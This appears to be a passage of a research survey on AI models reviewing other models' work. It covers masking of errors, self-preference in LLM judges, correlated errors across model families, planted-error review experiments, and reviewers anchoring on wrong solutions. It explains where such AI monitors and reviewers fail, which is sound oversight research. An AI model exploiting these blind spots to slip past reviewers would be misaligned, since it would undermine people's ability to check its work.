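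### Fewer errors, with a larger share masked

A stronger generator can have a much higher masking rate and still leave fewer masked errors. The masking rates in the example below come from Qwen2.5-72B's reviews of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The generators' accuracies (50% and 90%) and the reviewer's TPRs (0.90 and 0.95) are invented.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
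|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong and masked | 160 (32% of wrong) | 83 (83% of wrong) |
| Correct and accepted | 450 | 855 |
| Accepted in total | 610 | 938 |
| Wrong, as a share of accepted | 26% | 9% |

Someone who uses only accepted solutions is better off with the stronger generator, since 9% of its accepted solutions are wrong, compared with 26% of the weaker generator's. But review lowered the stronger generator's error rate only from 10% to 9%, while it lowered the weaker generator's from 50% to 26%.

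A modest improvement in the generator can increase the number of masked errors. With these rates, the stronger generator leaves fewer masked errors than the weaker one only if it is wrong less than about 19% of the time. If it were wrong 25% of the time, it would leave about 208 per thousand problems, compared with 160 for the weaker one. The rates would differ in practice, since Zhou and colleagues measured them only on problems that all 15 generators sometimes fail.

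Their own test of filtering supports this. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After the researchers discarded the solutions that GPT-4o rejected, the gap fell to 2.5 points. A better reviewer also made less difference when the generator was strong, and GPT-4o then had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On the logic and reading problems, both reviewers rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong solutions, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen did.

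### Self-review, family members and strangers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how the generator and reviewer are related, rather than how strong the generator is. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, factual questions, logic puzzles and Sudoku. They compared models reviewing their own solutions, those of another model from the same family, and those of a model from a different family.

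Their main measure is the gain from sampling solutions until the reviewer accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the result approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. With a for the generator's accuracy,

gain = a × TPR / [a × TPR + (1 − a)(1 − TNR)] − a

In the example above, the gain is about 24 percentage points for the weaker generator and 1 point for the stronger one. Lu and colleagues checked the formula by running the procedure on 144 pairs of models. The formula predicted the actual gains better when the generator had ten attempts than when it had three, as expected, because it assumes unlimited attempts.

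Gains were generally largest when the reviewer came from a different model family than the generator, and smallest when a model reviewed its own solutions. As models became better at solving the tasks, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues conclude that reviewers favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and they recommend choosing a reviewer that "thinks differently" from the generator.

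Zhou and colleagues' grid suggests a different interpretation. In self-review, the generator and reviewer are the same model, so a stronger reviewer always checks a stronger generator's mistakes, which are harder to catch. In review across families, every reviewer checks solutions from both weak and strong generators, so the reviewer is the main thing that changes. Self-review would therefore look worse for strong models even if no model favoured its own reasoning. Measuring the gain in accuracy exaggerates the difference further, because a generator that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

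Lu and colleagues have evidence that the relationship between generator and reviewer also matters. Pairs whose solutions were more similar had higher masking rates. This could reflect strength, since correct solutions to a problem tend to look alike and two strong models will therefore produce similar ones. But they also measured how predictable each generator's text was to each reviewer and subtracted the generator's average across reviewers, which largely removes differences between generators. More predictable text still went with more masking. The adjustment does not remove differences between reviewers, and some reviewers may be lenient for other reasons.

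Lu and colleagues also define model families narrowly. They treat a base model and its further-trained version as different families, as well as Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them. Some reviews "across families" are therefore between closely related models, which probably makes the benefit of an unrelated reviewer look smaller than it is.

Another possible reason strong models gain little from self-review is that they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that does this has probably removed the mistakes it can detect, so it is likely to miss the remaining ones again.

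A more recent experiment with a single generator showed less benefit from switching models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did not review them significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session, on a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude either. Using a single generator avoids confusing model strength with the relationship between generator and reviewer, but 30 pieces are too few to show that Claude's review and another model's are equally good. The planted errors also may not resemble the mistakes Claude makes by itself.

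### What remains when the question is the same

In Zhou and colleagues' grid, strong generators' mistakes were harder to catch even on the same problems. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) supports this with a different method. Seven models had to choose the better of two answers, one correct and one with a planted error. The researchers then took 200 questions whose flawed answers GPT-4o had written and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite those answers, keeping the questions, correct answers and types of error the same. All seven judges did worse on Claude's versions, and scores changed by an average of 17.8 points.

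The researchers planted the errors, so a faulty answer key is a less likely explanation here than in the grid. However, the experiment covers only two generators, and a planted error tests how well a model can disguise a mistake on request. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust automatic ratings of how visible an error is, because GPT-4o had rated the two sets of flawed answers as almost equally subtle, at 3.82 and 3.88.

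Holding the question constant has a much larger effect on models' apparent preference for their own mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 86% of the time, and stronger models generally did this more than weaker ones. Problem difficulty, rather than growing favouritism, may explain this trend, because a strong model's wrong answers come from problems it finds hard, and it may judge any answer to those problems badly.

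Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges prefer their own wrong answers by replacing them with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. In one reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better one, and the replacements about 29%. Only the 6.5-point difference can count as a preference for its own work. Across four earlier sets of experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, this comparison removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, but what remained was substantial for certain models.

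In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models reviewing answers to medical image questions were more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. They had each of six small models review answers from all six, and collected 122,364 judgments of wrong answers. Their statistical model adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was, how easy each generator's mistakes were to accept, and differences between questions. After these adjustments, all six reviewers still had higher odds of accepting their own mistakes, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. For example, a reviewer that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers to a question would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

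The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Roytburg and colleagues' judges could always compare an answer with a better one, while Jin and colleagues' reviewers saw one answer at a time. A model that generally favored its own answers would also accept more of its correct ones. Jin and colleagues tested for this with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and found the preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers. Estimates for individual models ranged from −7 to 26 points, and none was individually significant after correction for multiple tests.

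The reviewers in this experiment did not know which model had written an answer. They may have accepted their own mistakes because they would make them again. If so, another model prone to the same mistakes would accept them just as readily.

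## Measurements of whether different models miss the same errors

A second model helps less the more its mistakes coincide with the first's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose two models judge the same false claims, and the first accepts a share p₁ of them as true and the second a share p₂. Then

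share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share that both models would accept if their errors were unrelated. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and rises as the models make more of their errors on the same claims. Two models have correlated errors if they fail on the same items, or give the same wrong answer, more often than they would if their errors were independent.

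If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, both accept the same 4%, so the second model objects to 80% of the claims that the first wrongly accepts. If ρ is 0.3, both accept the same 8.8%, and the second objects to only 56% of the first model's mistakes. A second model that accepts 35% of false claims, but whose correlation with the first is only 0.1, would help no more, because both models would still accept the same 8.9%.

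### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

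On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked at random from the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Errors in the résumé ratings, measured against ratings by people, were also correlated.

More accurate models agreed more often on questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues estimated this with a regression that controlled for whether the two models came from the same company and, on Hugging Face, for their architecture and size. On HELM, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points on HELM and about 7 on Hugging Face. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3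 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, even though they come from different companies and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random choice is a low baseline because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so two unrelated models could both pick the same one. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measure, probably most for accurate models, and may account for part of the trend.

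The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. A reviewer that solves the question itself and accepts any matching answer masks an error only if it reaches the same wrong answer. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the generator got wrong, and agrees with the generator on 60% of those. It then masks 30% of the generator's errors. It rejects another 20% but has a different wrong answer, so it miscorrects them if it rewrites the solutions. Kim and colleagues simulated such a reviewer by using one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

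### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that takes account of accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if nothing connects their mistakes. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts only the agreement beyond this:

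CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement, they take the probabilities that both models assign to each option of a question, multiply them, and add up the products. The result is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. They then average it over all questions. If the models assign average probabilities q₁ and q₂ to the correct option, and each question has k options, then

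expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA is at most 1, and it is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, the calculation assigns a probability of 1 to its chosen answer and 0 to the other options.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 70% of the questions and both wrong on 10%, including 8% where they give the same wrong answer. The observed agreement is 78%, the expected agreement is 65.3%, and CAPA is about 0.37. On Kim and colleagues' measure, the pair scores 80%. If the two models always chose different wrong answers, that measure would fall to 0, but CAPA would still be about 0.13 because the models are right on the same questions more often than chance predicts. CAPA can therefore be high partly because some questions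 are easier than others for every model.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models' answers on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy, and more so in models trained to follow instructions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

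They also tested whether models judge similar models more leniently. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's CAPA with the judge and the share of its answers that the judge accepted was 0.84 on average. After they controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. These results link the similarity of two models' independent answers to leniency when one reviews the other, though the acceptance rate covers both right and wrong answers.

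The finding that accurate models err more alike comes mainly from multiple-choice tests, which may hide some shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and included one set of graduate-level science questions in two formats. Almost no question was missed by every model when answer options were given, but some were when the models had to write their own answers. On these written-answer questions, and on open-ended mathematics and code, the share that every model failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the correlations between pairs of models implied. A developer who relies on multiple-choice results could therefore overestimate the benefit of adding models.

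### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared mistakes in a setting closer to review, where models judge whether a claim is true. They used 15 models with public weights, from five families and with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Both models in a pair judge the same fixed claims without reviewing each other's work, so the experiment measures whether two potential reviewers make the same mistakes, but not how either would respond to the other's reasoning. The researchers note that errors may be more correlated when models see each other's reasoning.

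They measured each model's judgment in two ways. The first was its output, the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a prediction by a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims. The probe predicted whether the claim was true from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text. Two models might give the same answer but process the claim differently, in which case their probes could make less similar mistakes than their outputs.

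The models answered "Yes" so often that both outputs in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. To compare the outputs fairly with the probes, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs until the outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did.

| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if mistakes were unrelated | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
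| Correlation between mistakes (ρ) | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Pairs of probes accepted fewer false claims than pairs of model outputs because each probe was more accurate, but the probes' mistakes were no less correlated. A second kind of probe gave a similar result, and its mistakes were even more correlated. The probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims, while the models that produced the outputs had no such training and had their written reasoning switched off. Disagreement between two probes still exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

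With the probes in the table, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other probes, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was so small because, by the formula, about half of the shared mistakes would occur even without any correlation, and changing the family doesn't reduce those unless the new model is also more accurate.

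Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims with their opposites, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the dataset, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't catch an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as both models being right.

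In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict whether models err independently than checking whether they belong to the same family. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' responses together, since responses with similar structure compress better as a pair. To remove the effects of length and character frequencies, they compared each result with the result for shuffled versions of the same responses. They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks.

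Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose text differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark, even after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average partial correlation was −0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Groups of five models chosen by this measure of structural difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether the measure can also be used to pick better reviewers.

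### Two reviews of the same planted errors

Song's experiment measures overlap between reviewers that search finished work for errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. One error made a function count Saturdays as business days. Another, in a script on the Model Context Protocol, attributed the protocol to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

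Song compared ten ways of reviewing the work and ran each one three times on all 30 pieces, for 900 sessions in total. Claude reviewed each piece in the session that had produced it, a second time in that session, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the finished piece. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed it with and without the request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location, keywords and type of error.

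Song later excluded 44 sessions after an audit. Fourteen were failed calls, and the other 30 were one run of Claude's self-reviews. Song could not confirm that a model had produced the run's findings, which mostly appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files.

The overlap numbers come from the first run of two conditions in which the reviewer saw only the finished piece. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64.

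| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude found | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors and missed 65. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were unrelated, the expected number missed by both would be about 54 (94 × 86 / 150). The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, slightly higher than Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models judging claims. GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that Claude found but only 31% of those that Claude missed, so its overall detection rate of 43% overstates how much it adds after Claude's review.

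The 11 extra shared misses don't prove that the two models have the same blind spots, because some errors are harder for any reviewer to find. When it could see the request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the omissions, and Claude's fresh-session reviews showed a similar gap. The matching program could also create shared misses if it failed to recognize both reviewers' correct descriptions of the same error.

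### Whether the second review should come from another model

One Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review, also in a fresh session, added 8 for a total of 64, while a GPT-5.4 review added 29 for a total of 85. The difference between the two totals, 14 percentage points, was statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 7 to 22 points).

However, GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. This gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (p = .184, confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3), so the data are consistent with either a useful gain from mixing models or none.

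Claude's three fresh-session reviews of the full set also varied greatly, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The comparison above uses the best of these. The mixed pairs found more errors than the Claude pairs in every combination of runs (67 to 85, compared with 45 to 64), but these combinations reuse the same few reviews, so they are not independent repetitions.

Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, which is the share of errors found by at least one review that both found. The overlap averaged 52% for two fresh-session Claude reviews and 59% for two GPT-5.4 reviews. It was 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. Reviews by different models therefore differed somewhat more in which errors they found than repeated reviews by the same model, though differences in how many errors each review finds can also affect these percentages.

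Starting a new session with the same model seems to change much less. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped by 60% with its reviews in the original session, about as much as repeated reviews of the same kind overlapped with each other. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had introduced the fresh-session method using the same 30 pieces. Fresh-session review scored 28.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. This was significantly higher than the 21.7 for a second review in the original session, but not significantly higher than the 27.1 for a single review in that session. The paper's first version had reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single self-review, based on the first run, but Song withdrew that conclusion after the audit.

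Which model reviewed better seemed to depend on the material. In fresh-session reviews of code, Claude scored 40.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7. Song suggests that a model may better understand code written by its own model family, but didn't test this explanation or calculate uncertainty for these scores.

The experiment has only one generator, and its reviewers differ in training, company and ability, so it can't separate the value of a different model from the value of a stronger one. The Claude records also contain no raw model output, so even those that Song kept are unverified. Nobody checked the matching program's decisions by hand. The program can count an error as found when a reviewer names the right line but describes the wrong problem. It also compares keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session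 reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have missed some errors that Claude found, which would make GPT-5.4's contribution look larger than it was.

Song repeated the comparison on an existing collection of 900 model responses, 649 of which contained errors. Reviews by two different models caught 0.5 percentage points more of the erroneous responses than two reviews by the model that wrote them (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The collection used models from early 2024, and reviewers judged only whether each response contained an error, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the main one.

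### Adding more reviewers

In Song's experiment, a third review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the total from 85 errors to 87. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied why such gains shrink. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes carrying the same information is

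effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this measure, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. If the judges' mistakes were independent, they would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

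Some of these wrong answers may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Adjusting for that disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. But items that are easy for people can still be hard for every model, so this adjustment doesn't rule out shared difficulty.

Rejecting work on a single objection, as Kong and colleagues did with proofs, catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured this on short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All 110 defective programs had passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. One reading by GPT-5.6-terra caught 10.7% of them on average. Eight readings caught 30.0% and flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three model families caught 48.2% but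 flagged 36.0% of the correct programs.

If 100 of every 1,000 programs had defects of this kind, the pooled reviewers would catch about 18 more defective programs than the eight readings by one model, but they would also flag 180 more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed defect is than a needless check.

In this experiment, a reviewer could appear to miss defects that it had noticed but considered too minor to block the program. Eight readings by a stronger model from the generator's own company blocked 3.6% of the defective programs, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5.6-terra. When Dong counted any objection, including minor ones, the order reversed, with 59.1% for the model from the same company and 34.5% for GPT-5.6-terra. The different sampling settings complicate this comparison.

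Other misses may come from the task description. All three families missed the same 57 defective programs. Two models later judged that for 44 of these, the specification didn't determine the result the hidden tests required. This is weak evidence because one of those models had also run the study, but a different reviewer can't reliably find an error if the specification doesn't define the correct result.

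Dong also tried combining a model with a conventional program that applied rules from the data's documentation. Of 140 faulty data items, the program flagged 92 and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, leaving 28 that both missed. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 26, so their misses were almost unrelated, unlike those of Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment. The model also flagged 2.9% of the clean items, while the program flagged none.

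## Experiments that compare a reviewer's answer with and without another model's solution

Two models that make unrelated mistakes when they work separately can still give the same wrong answer, because the reviewer reads the generator's solution before answering. Zhang and Shrestha measured this effect on thousands of questions by comparing each reviewer's final answer with the answer it gave alone, as in the prime-counting example.

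### Three answers to every question

The experiments used 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most were from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions came from four domains: 2,500 competition mathematics problems, 2,500 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 832 Python programming tasks, and 901 questions in logic, reading and graduate-level science. Programs graded every answer, so the results don't depend on a language model's grading.

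In each domain, Zhang and Shrestha picked 12 pairs of models, some close in accuracy and others far apart. Both models in a pair answered every question alone, and then each reviewed the other's full solution. The 48 pairs across all domains gave 96 review directions, half with the stronger model as reviewer and half with the weaker. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each had one fixed solo answer per question. Any change in a reviewer's answer after it read the solution was therefore caused by the new prompt, not random variation.

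### Gain over the generator and gain over the stronger model

Most studies of review report the gain over the generator, which is the accuracy after review minus the generator's accuracy alone. Zhang and Shrestha also report the gain over the stronger model, which is the accuracy after review minus the accuracy of whichever model does better alone. Anyone who can run both models could use the stronger one by itself, so this second gain shows whether the review was worth doing. When the stronger model reviews, the two are related by

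gain over the generator = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

Llama-3.1-8B alone solved 40.9% of the mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B alone solved 80.6%, a capability gap of 39.6 points before rounding. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solutions, accuracy was about 74%. The review looks very effective compared with Llama alone, a gain of 33.2 points, but accuracy was 6.4 points lower than Qwen achieved alone. A developer would have got more right answers by giving Qwen the problems without Llama's solutions.

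Zhang and Shrestha use "capability transfer" for the part of a gain that the reviewer could have supplied alone, and "verification" only for accuracy beyond what either model reaches alone. They define both terms by outcome, so a repair counts as capability transfer if Qwen would have solved the problem alone, even if it found Llama's mistake by checking carefully.

They also measure how much a second model could add at best. The headroom of a pair is the share of questions that the weaker model gets right alone and the stronger one gets wrong. Someone who always picked the right answer when either model had it would beat the stronger model by exactly this amount. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share d of the questions, then

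headroom = (d − capability gap) / 2

For Llama and Qwen, d is 42.0%. Only Qwen was right on 40.8% of the problems and only Llama on 1.2%, so even perfect choices between their answers would have added only 1.2 points to Qwen's accuracy. Headroom is usually larger when the models have similar accuracy. On the academic questions, Qwen2.5-3B and Ministral-8B were 2.4 points apart and had a headroom of 13.6 points, compared with an average of 7.5 points over all 48 pairs.

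### How rarely review beat the stronger model

Zhang and Shrestha sorted the 96 directions by whether the 95% confidence intervals for the two gains excluded zero.

| Accuracy after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Below the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Above the generator, below the stronger model | 22 | – |
| Above the generator, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
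| Above both models | 1 | 8 |

The dashes mark outcomes that can't occur, because the generator is itself the stronger model when the weaker one reviews.

Review beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of the 96 directions, all in mathematics and the academic questions. Even if review had no effect, about two of the 96 intervals would lie above zero by chance, so one or two of the nine may be due to chance. With a stronger reviewer, final accuracy averaged 7.6 points above the generator's and 3.1 points below what the reviewer achieved alone. With a weaker reviewer, it averaged 1.6 points below the generator's. Some losses were much larger. On the programming tasks, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12.0 points.

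Eight of the nine successes had a weaker model reviewing a stronger one, and in seven of those the capability gap was at most 7 points. But of the 26 weaker reviewers with a gap under 8 points, seven beat the stronger model and seven made its results significantly worse. When the stronger model was wrong, the two groups used their own right answers about equally often (23% and 25% of the time). The main difference was that the successful reviewers kept 92% of the correct solutions they could not have produced themselves, while the harmful ones kept 72%.

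### Right answers that the reviewer gave up

Zhang and Shrestha then looked only at questions that the generator got wrong and the reviewer got right when working alone. On these questions, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed, and 17% when the weaker one did.

When stronger reviewers were right alone but wrong after reading the generator's solution, they gave the generator's wrong answer 53% of the time. For weaker reviewers the figure was 65%. Correlated errors of the kind Kim and colleagues measured can't explain these matches, because the reviewer didn't make the mistake when it worked alone. Zhang and Shrestha attribute them to anchoring, in which a reviewer's answer shifts towards the solution it has just read.

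The table below shows how review changed or preserved answers, as a share of all questions. On the remaining 70% or so, both models were right both alone and after review, or wrong both times.

| Right when working alone | After review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer | Right | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Only the reviewer | Wrong | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Only the generator | Right | 5.8% | 15.7% |
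| Only the generator | Wrong | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Neither | Right | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Both | Wrong | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The first two rows, combined with the shares that became the generator's answer, give a rough breakdown of the generator's errors on questions that only the reviewer had solved. A stronger reviewer repaired 46% of these errors by ending with the right answer, masked 29% by ending with the generator's answer, and miscorrected the other 25%. A weaker reviewer repaired 19%, masked 53% and miscorrected 28%. The repair rates are higher than the 40% and 17% because pairs that kept more right answers also supplied more of these questions.

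The true masking rates are probably somewhat higher than reported. For programming tasks, Zhang and Shrestha counted the final answer as the generator's only if the two programs were identical, so a reviewer that copied a faulty program and renamed one variable would appear to have miscorrected it.

The table also shows that a stronger reviewer did worse than it would have done alone because following the generator hurt on more questions than it helped. The reviewer lost right answers on 11.7% of all questions (9.8% + 1.9%) and gained them on 8.7% (5.8% + 2.9%). Most of the gains were on questions that the generator had solved correctly.

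Stronger reviewers resisted a wrong solution better when the generator was much weaker. They kept 60% of their right answers in pairs at least 14 points apart, and 33% in closer pairs. But the reviewers in the wider pairs still fell further below their solo accuracy, because they had more right answers to lose. The stronger model was the only one to solve 30% of all questions in those pairs, compared with 14% in the closer pairs.

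Within a given pair, reviewers also abandoned more right answers when their own solo solutions were long. Stronger reviewers kept 54% of their right answers when their solo solution was in the shortest quarter and 39% when it was in the longest. The length of the generator's solution had no measurable effect after Zhang and Shrestha accounted for the other features. Perhaps a longer derivation gives the reviewer more chances to adopt a wrong step from the generator's solution, but the experiment doesn't test this.

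### Reviewing one's own solution

A reviewer might lose right answers because it answers a second time under a different prompt. Luck could also contribute, since these are only the questions that the reviewer got right the first time. Zhang and Shrestha tested both possibilities with self-review, keeping the prompt and the questions but replacing the generator's solution with the reviewer's own.

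In mathematics, the reviewers kept 467 of 468 right answers when they read their own solutions, but only 306 when they read the generator's. On the academic questions, they kept 449 of 493 with their own solutions and 218 with the generator's. The clearest case was Ministral-8B, which had solved 22 problems that Qwen3-8B missed in one set of 1,000. It kept all 22 answers when it reviewed its own solutions but none when it reviewed Qwen's, and it switched to Qwen's answer on 20 of them.

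This rules out a second pass, the review prompt or luck as the main cause. It doesn't show that the models were good at reviewing their own work, because they seem to have kept whichever answer they were shown. Their accuracy in self-review stayed within five questions in 500 of their solo accuracy. In mathematics, they also kept almost all their right answers, so they can have corrected very few wrong ones.

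### Committing to an answer first

The review prompt told the reviewer to retain a correct solution, which may have encouraged it to defer to the generator. Zhang and Shrestha therefore tested four review directions with a prompt that omitted this instruction and asked the reviewer to solve the question and write down its own answer before using the generator's solution (commit-first review). The reviewers kept 231 of the 421 correct answers that they had and the generator did not, compared with 256 under the original prompt and 404 in self-review. The instruction to retain correct solutions therefore did not cause the reviewers to follow the generator.

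Having the reviewer commit to its own answer first didn't help because the generator's solution was already in the prompt, where the reviewer could read it before answering. On the academic questions, only about two-thirds of the committed answers matched those the same model gave alone. Across the four directions, 479 committed answers differed from the solo answers, and 270 of those matched the generator's answer. In mathematics, the reviewers often skipped the step. When a reviewer did commit to a right answer and the generator was wrong, the final answer stayed right in 143 of 144 cases. So the reviewers mostly lost their right answers while they were supposed to be working alone, before they compared the two solutions.

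*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had reported a much better result for commit-first judging on grade-school word problems. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it worked through the problem with the answer in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. One likely reason this result was better than Zhang and Shrestha's is that their reviewers had to finish with the right answer, while the judge only had to accept or reject one. It could reject a wrong answer even if its own was a different wrong one.

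Commit-first judging is safer when the model solves the problem before it receives anyone else's solution, but the judgment then depends on the model's own ability. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python programs in rounds. After each round, the search kept the programs that scored best on visible tests and on a judgment by Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel used hidden tests to check which programs were correct.

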